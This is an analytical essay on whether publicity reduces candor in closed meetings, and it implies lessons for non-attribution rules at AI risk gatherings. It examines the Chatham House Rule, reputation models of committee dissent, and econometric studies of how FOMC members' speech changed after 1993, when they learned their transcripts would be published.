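# Does publicity reduce candor in deliberative meetings? The evidence, and what it implies for non-attribution rules at AI risk meetings

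## What can be disclosed about a meeting, and how candor is measured

People who convene closed meetings commonly justify closing them by claiming that participants speak more frankly when outsiders will not learn what they said. Central bankers, diplomats and organisers of meetings on the risks of artificial intelligence all rely on this claim that publicity reduces candor. Candor here means saying what one believes, including doubts, disagreement and half-formed ideas. Publicity means the expectation that people outside the meeting will learn, now or later, what its participants said.

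In 1993, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, defended the privacy of Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings before a congressional committee. The FOMC sets US monetary policy and has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Greenspan said that members tried out ideas in the meetings and rejected many of them, which they could not do if they had to worry about half-thought-through notions becoming public. He feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes this testimony alongside the argument that people prepare more thoroughly when outsiders can see how they perform. Both arguments could be right, so a finding about candor does not settle the question of preparation, or vice versa.

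### What "closed" can mean

A "closed" meeting can restrict several things that a convener can set separately: who attends, whether the content is disclosed, whether speakers' names are disclosed with it, how detailed the record is, and how long outsiders wait to see it. Attribution means linking a statement to the named person who made it, and a record can be public without it.

The three large central banks that Hansen and colleagues compare all kept the public out of their policy meetings, but they differed in what they released afterward. As of 2014, the Federal Reserve released both minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the European Central Bank released neither, though it planned to open its older minutes after 30 years.

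The table places five common arrangements on these dimensions.

| Arrangement | Content outside the room | Names | Detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | Available to anyone | Yes | Everything, including tone and hesitation | None |
| Attributed transcript after a delay | Available to anyone, eventually | Yes | Nearly word for word | Five years at the FOMC |
| Unattributed minutes | Available to anyone | None in the discussion, though votes may carry names | Summary | About three weeks at the FOMC |
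| Chatham House Rule | Whatever participants choose to repeat | No | Whatever participants choose to repeat | None required |
| Full confidentiality | None | No | None | Permanent |

The table has no column for who is in the room because none of these arrangements determines that. Even in a fully confidential meeting, a speaker can be sitting next to the person who decides on her promotion.

One meeting can also fall in two rows. Since December 2004, the FOMC has published its minutes about three weeks after each meeting (Tsang and Yang 2023, *Agree to Disagree*). It releases the transcripts after five years. A member therefore speaks for both an unattributed summary that traders will read within weeks and a named, nearly verbatim record that historians and future employers can read later. When the committee agreed in 1993 to release transcripts, the public could already read official summaries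 of its meetings, so the change added names and detail, at a long delay. Evidence from that change bears only indirectly on what happens when a meeting goes from total secrecy to live television.

### The Chatham House Rule

A non-attribution rule lets participants use what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it. The best-known example comes from Chatham House, the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London. Under its current wording, participants may use the information they receive, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. Without the ban on revealing affiliations, a description such as "a deputy minister from a small Nordic country" would often be enough to identify someone.

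Chatham House's *Code of conduct* dates the Rule to 1927. On an earlier version of its explanatory page, Chatham House (2001) mentioned one refinement, in 1992, and gave a wording that also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at a meeting of the Institute. Today's text lacks that clause, which the Institute probably dropped when it revised the Rule again in 2002. Dropping it weakened the protection a little, because an outsider who knows which meeting a remark came from can more easily narrow down who made it.

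The Rule allows a participant to publish a remark the same evening, as long as the speaker isn't named. If only one person at the meeting could have known what the remark reveals, readers may work out who said it. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a handout for an industry conference, interprets the Rule as forbidding implicit identification as well as explicit naming, and tells organisers to share the list of participants only with those who attended. This interpretation is sensible, but it still depends on each participant correctly judging what outsiders could infer.

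The Rule also doesn't conceal speakers' identities from the other people at the meeting. Chatham House intends it for meetings where participants might feel constrained by their allegiance to an employer, a party, a government or an ideology, but it doesn't help a participant whose employer has a representative in the room. Enforcement is also weak. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks the Rule, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at events that others host. It said in 2001 that the Rule's success at those events depends on people seeing it as morally binding. Organisers who want more protection can hold a meeting "off the record", which Chatham House defines as meaning that nobody may use the information for publication.

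The Institute uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its meetings. It argues that the Rule lets people voice views their organisations may not share, and that people usually feel more relaxed when they need not worry about being quoted publicly. This is plausible, but people can feel relaxed without saying what they think, so a researcher testing the claim needs some measure of what they say.

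### Stand-ins for candor

Candor is how closely what someone says matches what she believes, but a transcript records only what she says. Researchers therefore have to measure observable substitutes for candor, and every one they have tried can change for unrelated reasons.

Most of the work on the FOMC measures candor by voiced dissent, which is any disagreement with the chair's proposal that a member states in discussion, however the member then votes. Votes alone are too coarse a measure because members sometimes vote for a policy they have argued against. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, argued for tighter policy because she was worried about inflation, then voted YES to leaving interest rates unchanged. Tsang and Yang find that 6.93% of all votes from 1976 to 2018 were NO votes. Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, read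 several decades of transcripts and found that members often favoured two or three different policies at a single meeting, while formal dissents stayed rare.

Publicity could explain this gap between talk and votes, since the votes were public and members expected the talk to stay private. Howes and colleagues offer another explanation. Members who dissented in one meeting had less influence on the committee's later decisions, so a member might vote YES to keep her standing with colleagues even if no outsider saw the tally.

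There are two ways to measure dissent from speech. The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and coded 1,205 stated preferences as −1 if the member wanted a lower interest rate than Greenspan proposed, 0 if the member agreed with him, and 1 if the member wanted a higher rate. Tsang and Yang trained a neural network that uses a member's words and the chair's to estimate the probability that the member voted NO. They treat that probability as "hidden dissent", so a member who votes YES can still score high.

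The network correctly predicted the vote for 84% of the observations held back from training. This number is hard to interpret by itself because only 244 of the 3,523 observations in the final data were NO votes, so a rule that always guessed YES would be right about 93% of the time on the raw data. The measure's relationship to the economy is better support for it. Hidden dissent is higher when inflation is higher and when unemployment is lower, while the votes do not follow the economy in these ways.

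The same result shows the main weakness of any dissent measure. If members disagree less in a slump because the right policy is more obvious, a fall in voiced dissent may just mean that they agree. A rise is ambiguous too, because a count of dissents alone cannot separate frank disagreement from posturing, which is taking a position to please an outside audience rather than to persuade anyone in the room.

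Questions and interruptions are easier to count. Hansen and colleagues record how many questions each member asked and how many separate statements each made, reasoning that a live argument produces many short turns. These counts capture the exploratory back-and-forth that Greenspan wanted to protect, but they miss blunt speech that was written in advance. They also depend on how the record is prepared. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, which may have removed small interjections that members were still making.

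Another approach asks whether members talk about the same things as each other. Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the vocabulary of the transcripts into themes (they chose 40) and estimates what share of each member's speech goes to each theme. They then compared each member with the committee average on the themes that best predicted dissent. One of their three formulas is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

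$$B = \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the member's share of speech on theme $k$ and $q_k$ is the committee's. Suppose there are only two themes and the committee spends 80% of its time on inflation and 20% on unemployment. A member who does the same scores 1. A member who splits her time evenly scores about 0.95, and one who speaks only about unemployment scores about 0.45. A rise in similarity could be a sign of people trying to fit in. But the measure covers subjects and ignores positions, so two members who both talk about inflation, one demanding higher rates and the other lower, look identical.

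The most direct check on candor is to compare what people say in the meeting with what they say in private. FOMC members submit anonymous projections, including the interest rate path each thinks appropriate. Tsang and Yang found that the spread of these rate projections explained a little over 12% of the variation in hidden dissent across meetings, so what members write anonymously is loosely related to what they say aloud. Because this compares whole meetings, it cannot show that any particular member held back. An experiment can show that by asking the same person the same question once in front of others and once alone. Even then, the private answer may not be the person's true belief, for instance if she doubts that it is really private.

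Participants' own reports are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the most quoted. They can describe motives that transcripts don't record. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young, career-oriented president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". Roos was speaking in the 1980s, when members did not expect anyone to publish transcripts, and the young president he described was afraid of people inside the committee. His remark is therefore good evidence of self-censorship but very little evidence about the effect of publicity. Greenspan's testimony has a different problem, because he was making a prediction while defending an arrangement he ran.

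Researchers can also assess the quality of a meeting's decisions instead of what people said. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making (2025)*, a manuscript on the FOMC, does this by estimating how members would have decided if they had no reputations to protect. Decision quality is a poor measure of candor, though it is arguably what everyone ultimately cares about. Measuring it requires a model of what the right decision would have been, and better preparation could improve decisions even while people became more guarded.

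### Separating publicity from everything else

The usual theory is that publicity changes speech because of career concerns. A speaker cares what outsiders, who might be future employers, politicians or fellow experts, will conclude about her competence or loyalty. She knows that they cannot see her ability directly and so infer it from her performance.

In the standard model, which the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1999, this gives people a reason to work. Hansen and colleagues state the condition for how much effort a member makes in period $t$:

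$$g'(a_t^*) = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \beta^s \, \frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_t + s h_\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the burden of a little more effort. The right side is the benefit to the member's reputation, summed over all future periods, with later ones discounted by $\beta$. Here $h_t$ is how precisely outsiders already know her ability, and $h_\varepsilon$ is how clearly her performance reveals it. Publicity raises $h_\varepsilon$, which raises the benefit, so she works harder. Once outsiders know her ability very precisely, $h_t$ is large, every term in the sum is close to zero, and publicity makes little difference.

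In theory, career concerns can also distort what people say in two opposite ways. Speakers who are unsure of their own ability tend to go along with the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else, while speakers who know their own ability may exaggerate their differences to look confident. Publicity strengthens either tendency. Hansen and colleagues expect newcomers to react more strongly to publicity than veterans, mostly by conforming, because they have more to prove and are less likely to know their own ability.

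Comparing closed meetings with open ones would be a poor way to test any of this, because conveners tend to close the meetings on the most sensitive subjects. Researchers instead look for a natural experiment, an event that changes the condition of interest for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the FOMC's 1993 change in this way. Pressure from Congress caused the change, which surprised most members.

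Surprise does not hold the rest of the world still, however. The economy moved through its cycle in the same years, and new members with more academic backgrounds joined the committee. A difference-in-differences design deals with part of this by comparing how much two groups change after the event. To take invented numbers, suppose newcomers asked six questions per meeting before the change and three after it, while veterans went from six to five. Newcomers dropped by three and veterans by one. If whatever else was happening affected both groups alike, the extra drop of two is the effect of publicity on newcomers over and above its effect on veterans. Hansen and colleagues do the same with years of experience in the Federal Reserve in place of two groups:

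$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta\,\text{FedExp}_{it} + \phi\,(\text{Trans}_t \times \text{FedExp}_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a measure of member $i$'s speech at meeting $t$, such as the number of questions. $\alpha_i$ accounts for each member's habits, and $\delta_t$ accounts for whatever affected the whole committee at that meeting. $\text{FedExp}_{it}$ is the member's years of experience, $\text{Trans}_t$ is 1 once members expected publication and 0 before, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, $\phi$, measures how the link between experience and speech changed once members expected publication. If publicity quieted newcomers more than veterans, $\phi$ is positive when $y_{it}$ counts questions.

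The design assumes that newcomers and veterans would have changed in parallel without the event, which nobody can check directly. It also cannot detect a shared loss of candor, because $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that affects every member equally. If publication had made all 19 members more guarded by the same amount, $\phi$ would be zero. A plain before-and-after comparison would pick up that shared loss, but could not separate it from the effects of the business cycle and everything else that changed around 1993.

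## The Federal Reserve after 1993: less disagreement voiced

Federal Reserve staff began taping FOMC meetings in the 1970s to help with writing the minutes. They transcribed each recording and later taped over it. From 1976 they kept the transcripts. Members knew they were being recorded, but most assumed that nothing but the minutes was kept. When they learned about the transcripts in October 1993, they realised that outsiders might soon read what they had said over the past 17 years, and might also read what they said from then on. Researchers can therefore compare what members of the same committee said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected outsiders to read them.

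### How members found out

The archive was a by-product of an earlier fight over secrecy. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes that fight. Until 1976 the committee produced a Memorandum of Discussion after each meeting, a narrative that could run past 100 pages and gave members' views by name. The committee released it after five years. In 1975 a law student, David Merrill, sued for quicker access and won in two courts. Arthur Burns, then chair of the Federal Reserve, feared more lawsuits and persuaded the committee to stop writing the memoranda. The committee instead published a longer summary, with phrases such as "a number of members felt" and "other members leaned toward."

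Burns apparently told staff to keep the transcripts from then on, in case the committee had to write memoranda for the meetings that lacked them. Stephen Axilrod, a senior staff member until 1986, later said he had tried to get approval to throw the transcripts away, but nobody would give it after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes.

FOMC members had already worked under a named record released after five years, and something similar returned in 1993. It is hard to tell whether members became franker when the names were dropped in 1976, because the oldest surviving transcript dates from March 29 of that year and there is hardly any word-for-word record from before the change.

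In 1993 the pressure came from Henry B. Gonzalez, a Texas congressman and long-standing critic of the Federal Reserve who had chaired the House Banking Committee since 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1993), the bill before his committee would have required the FOMC to release a videotape and verbatim transcript of each meeting within 60 days. Leaks had made the existing secrecy hard to defend. The FOMC waited about six weeks to publish its decisions, but between March 1989 and May 1993 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a third of them within a week.

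Gonzalez asked the Federal Reserve's governors and the presidents of its regional banks to testify that October and to describe any records of the meetings they knew of. On a conference call on October 5, Greenspan told them that raw material for writing memoranda still existed. They either misunderstood him or missed the significance, because they went on to discuss whether to revive the memoranda. On a second call, on October 15, he said more plainly that the Federal Reserve had "raw, unedited transcripts" going back more than ten years. Silas Keehn of the Chicago Fed replied that he would have to rewrite his testimony. Edward Boehne of the Philadelphia Fed said that the rules had turned out to be different from the ones members thought they were working under. He added "who knows?" about whether that would have changed what anyone said.

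Greenspan told Gonzalez's committee about the transcripts on October 19. The newspapers barely noticed until three days later, when a newsletter took up the story and Gonzalez opened an inquiry into whether the Federal Reserve had misled Congress. On November 16 the FOMC agreed to release its existing transcripts after five years, largely because Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. For future meetings, the members split evenly between lightly edited transcripts, a revival of the memorandum and fuller minutes. They put off the decision and kept taping their meetings. By July 1994 a subcommittee had recommended publishing future transcripts with a delay, and the FOMC formally adopted a five-year lag on February 2, 1995.

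Hansen and colleagues date the change to November 1993, the first meeting at which every member knew about the transcripts. But Greenspan said he had heard of them about a year earlier, and Todd thinks some governors had probably known for years. If those members were already speaking more cautiously, a before-and-after comparison understates the effect, though knowing that transcripts are kept is different from expecting them to be published.

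Nobody knew for certain until 1995 how long future transcripts would stay private. Gonzalez called the five-year plan "wholly inadequate", and his committee could subpoena documents and publish them. For the first year or so after the 1993 change, members may therefore have been reacting to the risk of much faster disclosure than they eventually got.

The FOMC was already publishing unattributed summaries of its meetings and a record of how each member voted. If members did become more guarded, it was because they expected transcripts with their names to be released after five years, or feared an earlier release.

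### What Greenspan predicted

Greenspan's warning to Congress was mostly about how the committee reached agreement. In the passage that Hansen and colleagues quote, he said that members changed their minds as evidence came up, and that this process would stop working if half-formed ideas "would soon be made public". A fall in dissent would be one sign that he was right, but he was at least as worried that members would stop thinking aloud, and people can think aloud without disagreeing with anyone.

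It isn't clear how much publicity he was warning against. The word "soon" fits a videotape released after 60 days better than a transcript released after five years. In a summary of their study for the economics site VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage report that he objected even to a five-year delay. Yet at the November 16 meeting he suggested going back to memoranda for future meetings and releasing them after only three years, reasoning that members would know in advance that their positions would come out. He was under heavy political pressure by then, so he may have seen this as the least bad option and still expected it to do damage.

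In his testimony of October 13, Greenspan (1993) opposed the whole of Gonzalez's bill, which would have reduced the privacy of the meetings, changed the status of the regional bank presidents, and let congressional auditors examine monetary policy. He described measures that increased political leverage over the Federal Reserve as "assaults on the defenses" that Congress had built around it. He therefore had good reason to stress the harm that openness would do.

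Other members disliked the prospect at least as much. Lawrence Lindsey, one of the governors, said he would prefer that the old transcripts never came out. If they had to, he wanted a delay as close to 30 years as possible, and five years was far down his list. But Robert Black, a former president of the Richmond Fed whose own remarks were in those transcripts, told the *Washington Post* that he wasn't worried about what they would show.

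### Why a lone dissenter loses standing

A member may avoid disagreeing in public because she could turn out to be wrong. Disagreement can also damage her reputation even if nobody ever finds out who was right, as *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) shows with a model of a three-member committee.

The committee has to decide whether to change interest rates. The economy is in one of two equally likely states, and a change is a good idea in only one of them. Each member forms a private view about which state it is. Smart members are always right, while the others are guessing and are right half the time. Each member is smart with probability $p$ ($\pi$ in the paper), independently of the others, and does not know whether she is smart. Members and outsiders both know $p$, but outsiders never learn the true state of the economy.

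A member is therefore right with probability $p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$, and wrong with probability $\frac{1-p}{2}$.

Outsiders cannot check the members' views against the truth, so they can only compare the views with each other. Smart members always agree, so if two members disagree, at least one was guessing. Suppose outsiders hear all three views, and one member disagrees with the other two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dissenter is smart is the probability that both she is smart and this pattern occurs, divided by the total probability of the pattern.

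If she is smart she must be right, so the other two must both be wrong. The probability of all this is

$$p\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The pattern as a whole can arise in two ways. Either she alone is right, or she alone is wrong:

$$\frac{1+p}{2}\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1-p}{2}\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1-p^2}{4}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the reputation of a lone dissenter:

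$$\frac{p(1-p)^2}{1-p^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}.$$

The same steps work for a member of the majority. If she is smart, the colleague who agrees with her is right and the third member is wrong. The probability that she is smart and this pattern occurs is $p \cdot \frac{1+p}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{p(1-p^2)}{4}$. The pattern's total probability is again $\frac{1-p^2}{4}$, so her reputation is exactly $p$, because one colleague's agreement and the other's disagreement cancel out.

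If a member is smart, all three agree only when both colleagues are right. The probability that a given member is smart and both colleagues are right is $p\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^2$. The probability that all three are right or all three are wrong is $\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^3 + \left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^3 = \frac{1+3p^2}{4}$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the formula in the last row of the table. Swank and colleagues state all three formulas, and the numbers come from substituting two values of $p$.

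| What outsiders hear | Probability that the member is smart | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She disagrees with the other two | $\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}$ | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| She and one colleague agree, the third disagrees | $p$ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All three agree | $\frac{p(1+p)^2}{1+3p^2}$ | 0.64 | 0.89 |

With $p = 0.5$, dissenting alone cuts a member's reputation from 0.50 to 0.17. With $p = 0.8$, it falls from 0.80 to 0.09. A lone dissenter therefore loses more reputation on a committee that outsiders already think highly of, because when most members are smart, two who agree are very probably right.

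Members don't necessarily hide their disagreements when outsiders can listen. If a member has to speak before she knows what her colleagues think, honesty is best for her reputation, because they are more likely than not to have reached the same view. With $p = 0.5$, her expected reputation is 0.50 if she says what she believes and about 0.38 if she says the opposite. Swank and colleagues assume that members prepare their statements in advance and in effect speak simultaneously, and they find that members share their views honestly in the recorded meeting. In their model, publicity instead gives members a reason to compare notes before the meeting starts.

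Members are tempted to conform once they know where the others stand. Members of Greenspan's FOMC were usually in this position, since he presented his proposal first and then asked everyone else to respond. In Meade and Stasavage's model, members also speak one after another. With $p = 0.5$, suppose the third speaker has heard both colleagues call for a rate increase that she privately thinks is a mistake. Her reputation is 0.17 if she says so, and 0.64 if she goes along and outsiders believe she means it.

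Outsiders may well realize this. If they assume that the last speaker always goes along, they learn nothing about her from her agreement, and her reputation stays at 0.50. That is three times what it would be if she dissented honestly, so she still has an incentive to agree.

The model assumes that outsiders never learn the truth, which looks wrong for the FOMC, because someone who reads a transcript five years later has a fair idea of how the economy turned out. If readers do learn the truth and $p = 0.5$, a member who was right has a reputation of 0.67 and one who was wrong has a reputation of zero, since smart members are never wrong. The lone dissenter has a one in four chance of being right, so her expected reputation is 0.17 if she speaks up and 0.50 if she goes along with the others. The gain from conforming shrinks from 0.48 to 0.33, but she still does better by conforming. Swank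 and colleagues say that most of their results do not depend on this assumption either.

In this model, closing the meeting protects candor but can make the decision worse. When outsiders see only the decision, members can disagree freely among themselves, but the decision affects their reputations. Suppose a rate change makes sense only if all three members favor it. Outsiders who see a change infer that everyone agreed, and with $p = 0.5$ each member's reputation rises to 0.64. If rates stay the same, outsiders suspect a split, and each member's reputation falls to 0.46. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change rates when only two of the three are convinced.

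### Voiced dissent before and after 1993

Meade coded the policy preferences that members voiced at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, roughly four years on each side of the discovery. She recorded 1,205 positions, nearly 17 per meeting, so the data include almost every participant apart from Greenspan, whether or not they had a vote that year. The data also include each speaker's district and years of experience and, for those who voted, whether their vote matched what they had said.

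Meade and Stasavage used these data to estimate how likely members were to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal before and after 1993. Their regressions control for several measures of the state of the economy and for the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts, since members might disagree more in some economic conditions. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement once they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts. In their 2004 working paper, they reported the same result for the committee's "bias", its view about which way rates would probably move next. In their VoxEU summary, they call the evidence clear but don't say how large the fall in disagreement was.

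They also ran two checks on their explanation. The first used the votes, which were public both before and after 1993. If publicity caused the decline in voiced disagreement, voting should not have changed, and it did not. This is only weak support, because members voted against the chair so rarely that the number of dissenting votes could not have fallen much.

The second check concerned how often members objected in the discussion and then voted yes. Members did this less often after 1993, as Meade and Stasavage had predicted. But this would have happened under almost any explanation for the fall in voiced dissent, because the gap between speech and votes has to narrow if members object less often and vote the same way as before. The second check therefore mostly repeats the original finding.

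### Whether the transcripts were the cause

The main difficulty is that the two periods being compared differed in many other ways. The earlier years included the recession of 1990–91 and a long series of rate cuts that took the Federal Reserve's main interest rate from 9¾ percent in early 1989 down to 3 percent. By December 1993 the committee was approaching its first increase in almost five years, so the discovery of the transcripts came within months of a turn in policy. Members may find it easier to agree about when to start raising rates than about how far to cut them. Controlling for economic conditions helps if the controls capture whatever about those conditions made members disagree.

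At almost the same time, in 1994, the FOMC also began to announce its decisions promptly instead of weeks later. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the Federal Reserve may also have started to put more weight on presenting a united front. If so, the fall in dissent would still be related to publicity, but it would not come from individual members worrying about how they would look in a transcript. They also mention that an influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor may have made discussions of monetary policy narrower and more technical at every central bank.

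Greenspan was in his second year as chair when the data begin and his eleventh when they end. Meade and Stasavage suggest that publicity may have allowed his views to dominate. But the authority he gained with experience could also have reduced dissent, whatever the disclosure rules, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

Light editing of the transcripts began with the 1994 meetings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, but it probably doesn't explain the decline in voiced disagreement. Meade was coding differences such as whether a member asked for higher rates or agreed with the chair, and light editing is unlikely to have turned the first into the second.

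Changes in membership are harder to dismiss. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds during these years, and they may have disagreed with Greenspan less, or more, than the people they replaced. To limit this problem, Hansen and colleagues based their main analysis on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, which let them compare the same people before and after. They also controlled for recessions, economic uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates.

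In that comparison, they found no fall in dissent. They used Meade's codes to learn which subjects members tended to discuss when disagreeing with Greenspan, then estimated the probability that each speaker was agreeing with him. After November 1993 this probability was on average about one percentage point lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the effect that Meade and Stasavage report was large and came from the same people becoming more cautious, one would expect at least a small fall in dissent here.

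The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the measures and the samples both differ. The estimate uses only the subjects that members talked about, while Meade read what they asked for, which is a better measure of disagreement. If part of the fall came from new members who agreed with Greenspan more than their predecessors had, that part would appear only in a sample that included them, and it would not mean that anyone had become less candid.

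Hansen and colleagues then applied their difference-in-differences design to the dissent variable from the earlier study. Newcomers and veterans did not differ significantly in how they changed, though the estimate was in the predicted direction, with newcomers dissenting less. The difference was significant when they replaced Meade's codes with their own text-based measure of dissent.

This result does not refute Meade and Stasavage, who looked for a change across the whole committee, which the difference-in-differences design cannot detect. Meade's codes also have only three values, so a modest difference between newcomers and veterans could easily go undetected. But the result somewhat weakens the case for the mechanism. A fall in dissent concentrated among the members with the most to prove would have been much harder to attribute to the business cycle or to Greenspan's growing authority.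 It seems likely that members voiced less disagreement after 1993, but it is rather less certain that the transcripts were the reason.

Even if the transcripts were the reason members voiced less disagreement in meetings, members may have raised their doubts privately instead. Swank and colleagues examined the same codes and found them broadly consistent with members having moved part of the debate into conversations before the meeting. A member who had already argued with the chair in his office and lost would have little reason to repeat the argument for the record.

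## More preparation and less exchange: what the transcripts show

Publishing the transcripts may have made FOMC members prepare more thoroughly, even if it also made them less willing to disagree. Economists call this extra preparation the discipline effect. A member who expects outsiders to read her remarks has more reason to study the economy between meetings, because the work will show in what she says. Hansen and colleagues looked in the transcripts for signs of more preparation and more conformity, and think they found both.

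### Why newcomers have more reason to prepare

In Holmström's model, publicity gives a speaker more reason to prepare, but less so once outsiders have a firm opinion of her ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publication raises $h_\varepsilon$, the clarity with which performance reveals ability, from 0.1 to 0.5. Outsiders know a newcomer's ability with precision $h_t = 1$ and a veteran's with precision $h_t = 10$, and the discount factor is $\beta = 0.9$ for both. The reputational benefit of a little more effort, which is the right side of Holmström's condition, then rises from 0.53 to 1.23 for the newcomer and from 0.08 to 0.32 for the veteran, so publication adds about three times as much to the newcomer's incentive.

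Hansen and colleagues treat the discipline effect as always stronger earlier in a career, but the formula implies an exception. If outsiders know almost nothing about someone ($h_t$ close to zero), they learn a lot from even an unclear view of her performance, and a clearer view adds little. Nobody joins the FOMC that unknown, so the exception probably doesn't matter here.

Newcomers also have the most reason to fit in. Hansen and colleagues cite the economists Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that inexperienced equity analysts stayed closer to the consensus forecast than experienced ones did.

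### Two discussions in each meeting

Hansen and colleagues analysed transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, from August 1987 to January 2006, totalling about 5.5 million words. They studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, which makes up half of the words, members presented their views of the economy after weeks of gathering information, and Greenspan usually said little. In the policy discussion, which makes up about a fifth, Greenspan spoke first and the other members responded to his proposal.

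Preparation should show most clearly in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion, where members have a definite position to agree or disagree with and less chance to script their answers.

Some of the measures count each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. The count of numbers includes only those written in digits, such as "99" but not "one". It serves as a proxy for preparation, on the assumption that members who had prepared well would cite data rather than talk in general terms.

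The other measures come from the 40-topic model, which the researchers estimated on the 26,645 statements in the two discussions. Many of the topics are easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. Two seem to cover talk about data, and their share of a member's speech is a second measure of preparation. The remaining measures, including each member's predicted agreement with Greenspan, use the topics that best predicted voiced dissent (12 in the economic discussion and 10 in the policy discussion).

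The topics that Hansen and colleagues plot over time rise and fall with the business cycle and show no obvious break in late 1993, so detecting any effect of publication requires a statistical comparison. The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997. Each observation is one member at one meeting, and 920 of the 1,220 observations come from the 19 core members, meaning those who were serving when the news broke.

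### Longer speeches and fewer questions

In the table, the "average change" columns compare the same members before and after November 1993. The "newcomer gap" columns give difference-in-differences estimates of how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. All figures are percentages of a pre-1993 average, and those in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 10% level.

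| Measure | Average change, economic discussion | Average change, policy discussion | Newcomer gap, economic discussion | Newcomer gap, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +30% | (+0.5%) | (+17%) |
| Statements | (−10%) | −16% | (−6%) | −34% |
| Questions | (−2.5%) | −29% | (−3%) | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data topics | (−1%) | (−1%) | +24% | (+6%) |
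| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | not estimated | (−1%) | not estimated | +3.5% |

After the change, members spoke less often in the policy discussion but at greater length, averaging about 5.3 statements of roughly 75 words each, compared with 6.3 of roughly 50 words before. It looks as if they had begun to read out prepared remarks. In the economic discussion, where members had always prepared something to say, turn-taking barely changed, but the use of numbers rose by half.

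The newcomer gaps are smaller than the percentages make them look. A newcomer made about 1.6 fewer statements per policy discussion than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, asked about half a question less and cited about 1.6 more numbers. The percentages for these gaps are also based on lower pre-1993 averages than those for the average changes. With the same averages for both, the gaps would be about 26% for statements, 37% for questions and 39% for numbers, which are still large relative to the average changes.

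Newcomers also changed what they talked about. In the economic discussion, their topics moved away from the committee's average, as one would expect if they brought information that others lacked. In the policy discussion, they kept to a narrower set of topics, and by one of the three similarity formulas their topics moved closer to their colleagues'. This contrast fits the theory well, and it would be hard to find in a study that treated each meeting as one block of text.

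The evidence on agreement with Greenspan is weaker. Newcomers' predicted agreement rose by about three percentage points relative to veterans', while the average for the whole group hardly moved. Together, these estimates would mean that newcomers agreed a little more after 1993 and veterans a little less. That is possible if veterans who were sure of their ability began to exaggerate their differences. But when Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 70 topics, the number that best predicted text held back from the model, the newcomer gap fell from 3.5% to 1.3% and was no longer significant. They describe the two estimates as similar in size, which seems to overstate the similarity. The gap was also insignificant when they used Meade's own codes.

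### Other explanations for the changes

The Federal Reserve lightly edited transcripts after 1993, which may have lowered the count of statements. Editing may also have raised the count of numbers, if an editor wrote "3 percent" where an earlier typist had written "three percent". It can't easily explain why members spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion, and it probably doesn't explain the newcomer gaps either, unless editors treated newcomers' remarks differently from veterans'.

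The arrival of more academic economists is a more serious problem. Hansen and colleagues followed the same 19 people throughout, but those people had new colleagues. A member who recently joined the Federal Reserve may adapt to more technical colleagues faster than one who has been there for 25 years. She would then cite more numbers and ask fewer questions even if nobody outside ever read a transcript.

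To address this, the researchers included all members and controlled for how many of a member's colleagues had doctorates. The estimates were identical, to the last decimal, to those without the control. The control could not have changed them, because at any one meeting that count differs between members only by whether they have a doctorate themselves, and the equation already accounts for each member's fixed characteristics and for everything common to a meeting. A useful check would have been to test whether newcomers responded more than veterans to the arrival of academics.

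Some of the other checks are more informative. The results on statements, questions and numbers in the policy discussion became much stronger when the researchers looked only at the regional bank presidents. This excluded the governors, whom Clinton was appointing and who worked alongside Greenspan in Washington. The results also held up, and mostly grew, when the researchers left out four members who had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993.

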